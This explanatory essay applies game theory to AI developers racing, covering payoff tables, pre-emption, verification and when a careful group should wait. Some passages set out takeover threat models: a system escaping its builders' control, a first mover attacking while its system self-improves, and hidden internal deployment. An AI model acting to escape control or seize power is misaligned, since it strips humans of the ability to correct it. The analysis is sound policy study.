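# Coordination failure among AI developers: should a careful group wait for consensus before building?

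## The argument for not waiting, and the ideas it rests on

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Such a system could do enormous good, but it could also do irreparable harm if its builders make mistakes or give it the wrong aims. A developer that takes both possibilities seriously can wait until people agree on what a very powerful system should aim at, or it can build before then, arguing that somebody else will otherwise get there first. The case for not waiting depends heavily on what rival developers do, so it draws on game theory as much as on ethics.

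Suppose three groups could each build such a system. One wants the system to benefit everyone and expects to need three years. It has the money and staff to start now, but it waits because people disagree about what the system should value and it does not want to decide for them. It guesses that a decent agreement would take ten years. The other two groups see no reason to wait. They test less and expect to finish in four years, and one of them wants a system that serves only its own government. In year four, one of their systems starts work while the first group is still seeking agreement.

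A *careful group* is a developer willing to give up speed for safety or for wider agreement on what its system should do. Its rivals are *less careful builders*, who accept a higher chance of disaster to finish sooner.

### What a group might wait for

The group in the example is waiting for agreement on values, meaning that a stated set of people agree, to a stated degree, on what a powerful AI system should aim at. A majority in one parliament is a very different target from near-unanimity among all living people. It also matters what people are asked to agree on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) focuses on human extinction partly because almost everyone can agree that it is worth avoiding. Agreement on what a system must never do may therefore come long before agreement on what it should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky,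 2004) sets a more ambitious aim, proposing that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.

A group might instead wait for better safety knowledge, which would come from engineers rather than public debate. The central problem is *alignment*, or getting an AI system to pursue the aims its builders intend. Managers face a milder version of this problem when they set targets for employees. If a manager pays a call centre by the number of calls it closes, staff will hang up on difficult customers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the same pattern in AI systems, which can follow an instruction literally in ways that defeat its purpose.

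The outcome that safety researchers fear most is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A failure of alignment in a very powerful system would be much worse than the everyday kind because it could leave the developer unable to fix the problem, whereas the manager of the call centre can change the pay scheme next month.

Finally, a group might wait for permission from the people its system will affect, or from governments entitled to speak for them. Permission differs from agreement on values, because people can share a developer's values and still object to the developer acting on those values without asking them. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's), raises the possibility that institutions and countries, some perhaps with nuclear weapons, would take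 extreme measures against a system that works exactly as its builders intend, simply because it does not serve their own values.

### Races and coordination failures

A *race* is a contest in which finishing first is worth enough to tempt each side to cut precautions. When two newspapers have the same scoop, for example, each editor would like another day to check the facts but knows that the paper that prints second will lose the scoop. Grey and Segerie count competitive pressure among the "risk amplifiers" of AI because it pushes developers to release systems before testing them adequately.

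Races can end in a *coordination failure*, an outcome that all parties like less than another they could reach together, but that none can leave on its own without losing something. At a concert, the front row stands for a better view, the row behind has to stand to see, and so on until the whole hall is standing. Everyone now has tired legs and no better view than before. They would all prefer that everyone sat, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

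The standing crowd is also an example of a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own. Such an outcome is stable, and it can be a good one, as when all drivers keep to the right. At the concert, though, everyone would be better off if they all sat. If each person would also gain by standing when everyone else is seated, the situation is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by standing whatever the others do, but all of them are worse off when everyone stands than when everyone sits.

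By late 2026, commentators were applying this vocabulary to the AI industry. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had publicly called for slower development. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations that September, Martin thought that the companies saw themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, with none willing to slow down without some assurance that the others would not take advantage. He also described a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if the technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. This is an outsider's reading of the companies' motives, but it fits their incentives, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

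Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, rejects that picture. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said the AI race is not a coordination problem because too many participants want to race. If he is right, the standing crowd is the wrong comparison, because some of the audience came to stand and a mutual promise to sit would not hold them. Karnofsky worked for one of the competitors when he said this, which gives him a close view of the industry but also some interest in the conclusion. The argument for not waiting does not depend on whether he is right, because it requires only that rivals will carry on, and eager rivals are at least as likely to do so as reluctant ones.

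### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI system gains large and lasting influence over what happens afterwards.
2. If the careful group waits, others will go on building, with fewer precautions.
3. Agreement on values will take longer than those others need to finish.
4. If the careful group does not wait, it can finish first, with a system that is safe enough and better than theirs.

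Therefore the careful group should not wait for agreement on values.

Premise 1 makes the order of finishing matter. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues for a stark version of it: once several parties hold systems that can improve themselves, the first to attack probably wins, by hiding while its system grows more intelligent and better armed at an exponential rate. But premise 1 is about the first to build, and a developer that finished first and then declined to press its advantage might soon have equals. So the premise needs either a long lead or a developer prepared to use a short one. On whether the influence would be "lasting", Grey and Segerie warn of value lock-in, in which AI freezes today's moral and political views in place before people have had time to improve on them. If the first system escapes its builders' control, the system gets the influence instead of them,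 so "whoever" in premise 1 may refer to the system itself.

Premise 2 combines a prediction that others will continue with a judgement that they will be less careful. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) argued that a developer that moves too fast could cause a catastrophe, while one that moves too slowly could leave a less cautious developer to cause it. He thought the situation would be nerve-wracking even if safety took little extra effort. If a safe system took only about 10 per cent more effort than a dangerous one, some of the many developers may still not make that effort, and in his account one developer's mistake could endanger everyone. The premise also assumes that the careful group's decision has little effect on its rivals' behaviour, so it does not cover a group whose restraint would persuade others to slow down.

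Premise 3 compares two lengths of time, and nobody knows either of them well. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. Respondents in Asia expected this in 30 years and those in North America in 74. The survey is far too old to serve as a forecast now, but the spread shows why the date matters. Seventy-four years might be enough to reach broad agreement on values, but the four years that the rivals need in the example almost certainly would not be. A group can also shorten the wait by seeking agreement on less, such as a list of things the system must not do.

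Premise 4 is the most demanding for the careful group, which has to be fast enough to win, competent enough to avoid disaster, and right that its own system would be better than the alternatives. "Safe enough" is a comparative standard. A system with a one-in-ten chance of causing catastrophe would fail any ordinary safety test, yet a group might go ahead with it if convinced that its rivals were running a three-in-ten chance. Karnofsky accepts in principle that a developer should deploy its system if holding back is riskier than going ahead. He adds that these risks are hard to assess, and that developers will easily persuade themselves that their own systems are safer.

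### If one of the premises is false

Suppose that premise 1 is false and finishing first brings only a temporary advantage, as it does with most products. The careful group could then spend ten years on consultation and three on building, and still offer the world something better than what it has. The group would lose sales, and people would live with worse systems in the meantime, which is a real harm but not a permanent one.

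Advocates of a general halt hope to make premise 2 false. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* argues that humanity should collectively wait and build consensus around a better path. The four premises don't refute this, because they concern one group waiting while others continue. If all three groups in the example stop, none overtakes another. The proposal and the argument for not waiting can both be correct, because a general halt can be the best outcome even if a *unilateral pause*, in which one developer delays without a matching promise from the others, is a poor substitute. Premise 2 is also false if the rivals are careful. The group then loses much less by letting them win, though it may still dislike their aims.

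If premise 3 is false, the group can wait for agreement and still finish first. In the example, it needs three years and its rivals need four, so it has a *lead* of one year. An agreement that took six months would use up half of that lead. Even when full agreement takes ten years, the group can use some of its lead to consult people. The argument therefore counts only against waiting longer than the lead allows.

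Premise 4 can fail in several ways, and some of them are reasons not to build. A group that is too slow to win adds another competitor to the race and may frighten the others into hurrying. If its system is not safe enough, the group causes the disaster it set out to prevent. A group whose system is no better than its rivals' has taken the risk for no benefit. In any of these cases, the group would do more good by other means. Karnofsky's suggestions include sharing safety techniques widely, demonstrating the dangers so that others slow down, and working towards monitoring by governments.

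If the premise is false, the group loses this reason for going ahead, but it doesn't follow that the group should wait. Critch and Krueger point out that AI could help relieve poverty and automate medical research, and that safe, powerful systems might protect humanity against other catastrophes. Even a group with no rivals would have to weigh those benefits against the value of a wider agreement.

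Even if all four premises are true, they do not rule out the other two kinds of waiting, which are waiting for safety knowledge and waiting for permission. Premise 4 already requires safety knowledge, so a group that does not yet know how to make its system safe enough cannot use the argument until it learns. None of the premises concerns permission, so someone could accept all four and still hold that no private group may settle a matter of this size for everybody else, however good the likely result. Lack of permission could also make premise 4 false, because the group may not finish first if other countries are prepared to use force against a project they never agreed to.

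## What waiting gains and what it risks

A town can decide against damming a valley and change its mind next year, but it can't restore the valley once it's flooded. Suppose the dam would be worth 100 to the town, and the valley will turn out to be worth either nothing or 180, with equal odds. The valley is worth 90 on average, so if the town had to decide now, it would do better to build. But if it will learn the valley's true worth within a year, it can wait and build only if the valley proves worthless. It then expects 140 (half of 100 plus half of 180), minus whatever it loses by going a year without the dam. Before subtracting that loss, waiting is worth 40 more than building now, entirely because the town can act on what it learns.

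Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this reasoning to wild land. They concluded that people should be slower to convert land irreversibly when they are unsure what it will be worth later. Dixit and Pindyck applied the idea to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that can delay an irreversible investment should go ahead only if the expected return covers both the cost and the value of the chance to wait and see, which the firm gives up by investing.

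The careful group is in a similar position to the town deciding whether to flood its valley. Value lock-in or loss of control could make it impossible to take back a very powerful AI system. Waiting gives the group time to find out what people agree on and learn how to make the system safer, but people miss out on the good the system would have done in the meantime. However, the town owns its valley, so no one else can flood it. If another developer could build such a system first, waiting might not preserve the group's options.

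### Rivals who can move first

Economists call this problem pre-emption. Suppose two firms can each install a machine whose price falls every year, and both would do best if both installed it in year ten. A firm that installs it in year nine has the better machine to itself for a while, so its rival plans to install it in year eight, and the date keeps getting earlier. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms the threat of pre-emption leaves the leader and the follower with equal earnings. As long as the leader would earn more, the follower has a reason to move a little earlier, so the date settles only when the leader has to move so early that leading is no longer an advantage.

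Competition does not push firms to move early in every market. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if a firm gains little enough by pre-empting its rival, both can also wait until the late date that suits them best. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* shows that in a growing market with volatile enough demand, the only equilibrium is for both firms to invest together, at the date that is best for society. So how much a rival reduces the value of waiting depends on how much the first mover gains.

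In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The two firms always take the technology at least as far as a single firm would, and may take it further, even when each can see at once that the other has stopped.

### A five-year example

In this illustrative example, a disaster is worth 0 and a safe system whose aims people have agreed on is worth 1. If the careful group builds now, it has a 0.7 chance of avoiding disaster, and a success is worth 0.9 because the group chose the aims without agreement. Building now is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A system built after five years of waiting is worth 0.9. If a rival finishes first, the outcome is worth 0.3, though this would be higher if the rival had similar aims and lower if it had hostile ones.

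Suppose rivals finish at a constant rate of r per year, so that if none has finished yet, one is as likely to finish in year five as in year one. Then the chance that no rival finishes during the five years is q = exp(−5r), and waiting is worth 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q).

| Rivals' rate, r | Chance that no rival finishes in five years, q | Worth of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.84 | wait |
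| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.77 | wait |
| 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.66 | wait |
| 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.63 | about equal |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.52 | build now |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.43 | build now |

The two choices are equally good when q is 0.55, which corresponds to an r of about 0.12. Waiting is better if the group thinks the chance of a rival finishing within five years is below 45%.

The rate r covers all the rivals together, so it can be high even when no single rival looks threatening. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were probably never serious contenders. But if each had only a 0.2% chance of finishing in a given year, their combined rate would be about 0.14, and the group would do better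 to build now.

A constant rate is also a strong assumption. If the rivals were certain to finish in year four, as in the opening example, a wait shorter than the group's lead would add almost no risk, and a longer one would always let the rivals finish first.

### Loosening the assumptions

The calculation so far assumes that a group that starts now is sure to finish first. If building takes three years whenever the group starts, it must stay ahead of its rivals for three years if it starts now and for eight if it waits. At r = 0.2, the figure for starting now falls from 0.63 to 0.48, and the figure for waiting falls from 0.52 to 0.42. The break-even rate stays the same because both plans include three years of building, so the risk of being overtaken during those years reduces each plan's advantage over a rival's victory by the same proportion. The choice matters less, however, because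 the gap between the plans at r = 0.2 falls from 0.11 to 0.06.

The group's start might also make the rivals hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a state that races can convince its opponents that they must race too, so the belief in a race may be self-fulfilling. Suppose r is 0.15 and building takes three years, so that starting now is worth 0.51 and waiting is worth 0.48. If the group's start pushes the rivals' rate above 0.20 while the group builds, waiting becomes the better plan.

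But a group that waits still has to start building eventually. If its rivals would speed up just as much then, the effect cancels out and the break-even rate returns to 0.12. The rivals' alarm is a reason to wait only if a project with wide agreement behind it would alarm them less. That seems plausible for foreign governments, which might have taken part in the agreement, but less plausible for a company that mainly fears losing customers.

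The group's restraint could slow its rivals down, but one model suggests the delay would be short. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three AI companies that each divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research into more capable systems. If one company almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. But in the model, even halving a company's capability research delays it only from 18 months to 22, because its computing power keeps growing. By the same formula, a cut to 35% delays the rivals by about two months, which is too little to make up for a five-year wait.

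Gan also found that when one company slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize for leading is large compared with what every surviving company keeps anyway, but speed up if the prize is comparatively small. The model's numbers are illustrative, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### Waiting for safety and waiting for agreement

The 0.9 for a system built after five years combines two improvements. Suppose that safety research raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 0.7 to 0.9, and agreement raises the value of success from 0.9 to 1. With agreement alone, the later system would be worth 0.70, and waiting would be better than building now only if r were below about 0.04. With the safety research alone, it would be worth 0.81, and r would have to be below about 0.09.

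On these numbers, agreement on values is a weak reason to wait five years, but this depends heavily on how good the group thinks its own choice of aims would be. If it rates a success without agreement at 0.5 rather than 0.9, agreement alone justifies the wait for any r up to about 0.42. A group confident in its own values will see little reason to wait for others to agree, and that confidence needs checking.

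Safety improves with time only if somebody is learning how to improve it. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage of development to 36% of what it would have been. Without such learning, delay makes things worse because people live longer with the dangerous systems that already exist. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume instead that safety advances at a steady rate whatever the firms do. If safety advances at half the top speed of development, a developer that is one year's work ahead must pause for two years to let safety catch up. The risk falls during that pause but does not disappear.

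Slower development may not produce more safety knowledge. Researchers may need the most capable systems to study how such systems go wrong, and those systems may also be able to do some of the research. If so, slowing development slows safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that when development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems, and so know less by the time systems reach any given level of capability. This is a good argument for slowing the whole industry. But if only one group waits, its rivals keep producing newer systems, and the waiting group's researchers can study those only if the rivals give them access.

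If Gan's figure of 0.36 applies to the careful group, though, one year of safety research would cut its chance of disaster from 0.30 to about 0.12. A system built then, still without agreement on values, would be worth 0.79. Even at r = 0.2, a one-year wait would be worth 0.70, compared with 0.63 for starting now and 0.52 for waiting five years. The 0.36 deserves little trust, since Gan fitted it to the AI Futures Project's judgement that a system of outside safety assessments would cut a 75% risk of catastrophe to about 40%. Still, a short wait can be better than starting now even when a long wait is worse. This tends to happen when the first months of safety work achieve more than later ones.

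As a rough rule, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the value of the group's system by more than r times the current difference in value between it and a rival's. That difference starts at 0.63 − 0.3 = 0.33, so if r is 0.2, the first year has to add about 0.07. As the group's system improves, the group has more to lose to a rival, so each further year has to add more.

### What being first is worth

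All of these calculations assume that whoever finishes first decides what happens next, as premise 1 requires. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the case for that premise before arguing against it. AI systems as able as the best human experts could do most work and speed up science and technology, and a large technological advantage would become a military one. The winner would then have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough to dominate the world. Even a small lead might be enough if AI systems began improving their successors, because each improvement would speed up the next and widen the lead.

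Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on AI reportedly influenced US policy circles, gave another reason to want the lead. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he argued that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. If so, a group that starts now could still wait later, by building up a lead and using it to proceed cautiously at the most dangerous stage. If this raised the group's chance of avoiding disaster from 0.7 to 0.8, starting now would be worth 0.72, and the break-even rate would fall from 0.12 to about 0.07. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the lead would be used for safety. They point out that the US government has announced its intention to dominate AI while showing little concern for alignment.

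#### Rivals may catch up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the advantage of winning may come from the size of the lead rather than from reaching any particular level first. A country 15 steps ahead might dominate its competitors, while one a single step ahead might not. But Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start in a patent race can sometimes shut out the competition, depending on whether the firm behind can leapfrog the leader.

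An AI developer that falls behind can catch up by training its own system on the outputs of the leader's, and a state can steal the leader's system outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, but only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. They acknowledge that better security, possibly developed with help from AI, could protect a lead. In Gan's model, a company one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one in three when all are level. But Gan assumes how fast the companies race and calculates from that how much a lead must be worth to them, so the model cannot establish how much a lead is worth in reality.

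If rivals can catch up, losing the race is less bad and waiting looks better. By how much depends on what the group fears. Suppose the 0.3 for a rival's victory stands for an even chance of disaster and an even chance of a working system worth 0.6. By catching up, the group might raise the 0.6 to 0.8, but it cannot catch up after a disaster. The rival's victory is then worth 0.4, and the break-even rate rises only from 0.12 to about 0.16. Now suppose the rival's system is sure to work but is worth only 0.3 because it serves the wrong aims, and that catching up would raise this to 0.6. The break-even rate jumps to about 0.46. So the prospect of catching up helps a group that fears a rival's dominance far more than one that fears a rival's carelessness. (Rivals who catch up would also reduce the worth of the group's own victory, which these figures ignore.)

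Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw a stronger conclusion from a table of payoffs for two states, in which only the order of the numbers matters. On the view they oppose, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. They lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and the payoff when both race to 1, because racing is so dangerous. A state then no longer does better by racing if the other holds back.

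If the other state races, however, racing still has the higher payoff, 1 compared with 0, and under premise 2 the careful group's rivals will go on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its opponent is certain to race. But they may understate their own case in their table. If the winner's advantage is smaller than people think, the loser should also be better off than people think, yet they leave the loser's payoff at 0. If that payoff rose above 1, holding back would be at least as good as racing whatever the other state did.

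#### The winner may not keep the prize

A lead could also provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, note that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI, since leaders may dismiss the danger as science fiction and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But they think either country might accept a risk of nuclear war if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. In the five-year example with r at 0.2, a one-in-six chance of a ruinous war would cancel the advantage of starting now if a later project with wide agreement carried no such risk.

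Rendall and colleagues regard loss of control as the worst of the three dangers in a race, ahead of war and defeat by a rival. Even the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would gain no advantage if it lost control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that loss of control would be more likely if AI systems rapidly improved their successors, because people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes. Such rapid improvement is also the most likely way for one developer to gain an overwhelming lead.

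This danger makes building now less valuable, but it also makes it worse to let a less careful builder finish first. Suppose it halves the value of any system completed in the next five years, whoever builds it. Starting now is then worth about 0.32 and a rival finishing first is worth 0.15, while the group's later system is still worth 0.9. At r = 0.2, waiting is worth 0.43, more than starting now, and the break-even rate rises from 0.12 to about 0.30. If nobody could control a system built in the next five years, starting now would be worth nothing, and waiting would be better however fast the rivals were.

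All of this assumes that five years of work would make such systems easier to control. If it would not, the later system's value also halves, and the break-even rate returns to 0.12.

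## Why developers who would all prefer to slow down may still race

The careful group's rivals also have to decide how fast to go, and each of them is watching the others. Suppose there are just two developers, and each can either race or slow down. If both slow down, each ends up with something worth 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. If both race, neither gets ahead, both cut their testing, and each gets 2. (How much testing to cut is a choice in its own right, which these payoffs take as settled.)

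The developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a developer a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races, so both race and get 2 when they could each have had 3 by slowing down. Reassurance would not help, because even a developer certain that its rival would slow down would do better by racing.

Suppose a disaster could also leave both developers with 0, and that its probability is 0.3 if one of them races and 0.5 if both do.

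| What the two developers do | Payoffs if nothing goes wrong | Chance of disaster | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 each | 0 | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 0.3 | 2.8 for the racer, 0.7 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 0.5 | 1 each |

If its rival slows down, a developer now does better by slowing down too (3 versus 2.8). If the rival races, the developer still does better by racing (1 versus 0.7). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both developers slow down and one in which both race. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, or a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. A hunter who doubts his partner will leave to chase a hare, which he can catch alone.

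A developer in this position can choose without being certain what its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability p, slowing is better when 3p + 0.7(1 − p) is more than 2.8p + (1 − p), which is true when p is above 0.6. When p is 0.5, slowing is worth 1.85 and racing 1.9, so two developers who each give the other a 50% chance of slowing will both race. They will get 1 each, although both would much prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down.

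### When developers disagree about the risk

The two games differ only in the chance of disaster. If a lone racer runs a risk of d, racing alone is worth 4(1 − d), which is less than the 3 each developer gets when both slow down once d passes 0.25. The developers in the table are in a prisoner's dilemma below that level and in an assurance game above it, as long as racing is still the better reply to a rival that races. If one racer creates a risk of 0.3 and a second would push it above 0.65, slowing down is best whatever the rival does. So a developer that changes its mind about the danger may be in a different game, even though the technology and the prizes are the same.

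Developers who disagree about the danger expect different payoffs from the same choices. Suppose the first believes the figures in the table, while the second puts the risk of disaster at 0.1 if one races and 0.2 if both do. If the first slows down, the second expects 3.6 from racing and 3 from slowing. If the first races, the second expects 1.6 from racing and 0.9 from slowing, so it races either way. If the first developer knows this, it races too, because it expects 1 from racing and 0.7 from slowing. It then takes part in a race that it thinks has an even chance of ending in disaster.

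AI researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be. In 2022, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, surveyed more than 550 of them. She reported in Time that nearly half saw at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. The rest put the chance lower.

Two developers may also race when both are worried about the danger but neither knows that the other is. Suppose each will slow down only if it sees at least a 60% chance that the other will too. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is unworried and will race, it can put the chance of the other slowing at no more than 50%, so both race. A public demonstration of the danger might help more than two private ones, because each developer would also know that the other had seen it.

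### Five conditions for cooperation

The 60% threshold is one case of an inequality that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, wrote down for any two developers. They drew five conditions from it. The first is trust, meaning confidence that the other side will cooperate, which is p in the example. The other four concern the payoffs and affect how much trust a developer needs:

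- shared upside: slowing down together is worth more;
- low exposure: slowing down alone costs less;
- low advantage: racing alone gains less;
- shared downside: racing together is worse for everyone.

In the example, raising the payoff for slowing together by 0.2, or lowering the payoff for racing alone by 0.2, reduces the necessary trust from 60% to 43%. Raising the payoff for slowing alone by 0.2, or lowering the payoff for racing together by 0.2, reduces it to 33%. Protecting a developer that slows down alone may therefore reduce the necessary trust more than rewarding developers that slow down together, though this depends on the payoffs.

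Askell and colleagues mention agreements to share the gains from winning, which would reduce both exposure and advantage. Suppose a lone racer that avoids disaster has to give 0.5 of its payoff of 4 to the developer that slowed. Racing alone is then worth 2.45 and slowing alone 1.05, so slowing is better whatever the other developer does. In the original prisoner's dilemma, racing remains better despite the same transfer, since it yields 3.5 rather than 3 if the other developer slows and 2 rather than 1.5 if the other races. This fits Askell and colleagues' more general point that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but many changes that solve a stag hunt are too weak to solve a prisoner's dilemma.

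Even in a prisoner's dilemma, repetition can help developers hold back. Suppose the two developers choose again every year, and each will race permanently once the other has raced. A developer that races first gains 1 that year but loses 1 in every later year, so it ends up worse off if it expects more than one further year of competition. But Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. If a single year's lead decides everything, as in the strong version of premise 1, a developer that races first may never face retaliation.

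All three were working at OpenAI when they wrote this, so they had a stake in the idea that the industry could solve the problem itself. They were open about how much their model leaves out. Companies can cooperate by degrees, neglect safety without deciding to, and be unsure whether a rival has kept its word.

### Pacing, and what hidden progress does to it

Real developers can also change speed as they go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can do this. Once either firm's technology gets ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Racing means developing at top speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety, which advances more slowly.

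Whether the firms race depends on the size of the risk. If it is low, a firm gains by breaking away from joint pacing even if its rival then races too, so no threat or promise can keep them at the slower speed. If it is high, a firm does better by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing cannot be an equilibrium. Between those levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the assurance game.

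That middle range runs from (1 − g)(a − b) to (1 − g)a, where g is the speed of safety as a share of the firms' top speed, a is the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profit, and b is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The lower limit is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing, and the upper limit is the growth a firm gives up if it paces alone. Suppose a year at top speed multiplies a firm's own profit by 2.7 and roughly halves its rival's (a = 1, b = 0.7), while safety moves at half that speed (g = 0.5). Both equilibria then exist when the chance of disaster is between about 14% and 39% for each year spent ahead of safety.

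In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.345 by racing on, measured against its starting profit. If it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, it earns 0.340. By the same formulas, it would earn about 0.370 if the rival joined it in pacing. Slowing down risks 0.005 to gain 0.025, so it is worth trying if the firm sees more than about a 17% chance that the rival will join in. The developers in the table needed a 60% chance, but they could not change their minds, whereas this firm can start racing again as soon as it sees that its rival has not slowed.

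In the middle range, both firms may keep pacing if each knows that once either races, both will race from then on. This works only if they start before safety has fallen too far behind. After that, the leader in the model prefers to race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and would still leave it exposed to disaster. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and when the firms are more patient. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted the harm to society would find it easier to pace.

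The threat depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing, and an AI developer can use a model internally for months before anyone outside knows about it. Fudenberg and Koh represented this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm can race unseen during the lag and gain a lead that its rival cannot close by the time it responds. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the figures above, if the firms value profit a year away at about 60% of profit today and face a constant risk of 18% a year whenever they are ahead of safety, the longest tolerable lag under their formula is about five months. If the risk is 26% a year, it is about 16 months, because racing is more dangerous for the firm that does it.

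Gan considered the opposite extreme, in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. In the model, no company can then get ahead, and they all slow to the speed they would have chosen jointly. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings to themselves, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### Promising to slow down if others do

The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. A developer can turn that preference into a promise to slow down if its rival does. If two developers could each see what the other was doing and match it immediately, neither could race alone. They would have to choose between slowing together, with a payoff of 3 each, and racing together, with a payoff of 2 each without the disaster risk and 1 with it. Both would do better by slowing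 in either case, so matching would solve even the prisoner's dilemma.

A promise to slow down if the other developer does is not enough to end a race. Two developers can both make that promise and keep racing without breaking it, so one has to slow down first or they have to agree on a date to slow down together. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would also gain by making the promise and then racing in secret.

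In the prisoner's dilemma, verification has to make cheating unprofitable. If inspectors catch a secret racer with probability v, early enough for the honest developer to race as well, cheating is worth 4(1 − v) + 2v. This is less than the 3 from slowing down together only if v is above a half. In the assurance game, verification only has to provide reassurance, because neither developer wants to cheat a partner that slows down, but each fears that the other may be racing out of mistrust. An inspection that finds nothing can provide enough reassurance even if it is unreliable. A developer that starts out 50% confident that the other is slowing down reaches the 60% it needs to slow down itself if the inspection had a one in three chance of catching a racer.

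Inspectors who see models before release could shorten the lag that undermines pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, work inside the companies. Askell and colleagues recommend that developers share information a little at a time. If both do so, neither risks much at any one step, and each learns from the early steps whether to trust the other with more.

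Inspectors also have to check how fast companies are developing AI if inspections are to slow the race. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and agreed to audits of their safety controls. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on how fast they develop. In the model, it does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

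Faster detection of a rival's stop can make things worse. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms. A firm that stops can never restart, its rival learns of the stop only after a delay, and the rival may be a type that never stops. In one example, each firm gives the other only about an 8% chance of being willing to stop, but the danger is so great that stopping can still be worth the risk. If their unit of time is a year, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium when news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. When it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither ever stops. When it takes less than seven months, a firm willing to stop does better by stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

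If developers promise to slow down only if everyone else does, one refusal releases all the others. If each of five rivals has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 59%, and with ten rivals it is 35%. Suspicion can also cause a race, even if nobody refuses. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms that would both be willing to stop still race until disaster strikes if they think it likely enough that their rival will never stop. A company might also make the promise for the good publicity, knowing that it will never have to keep it.

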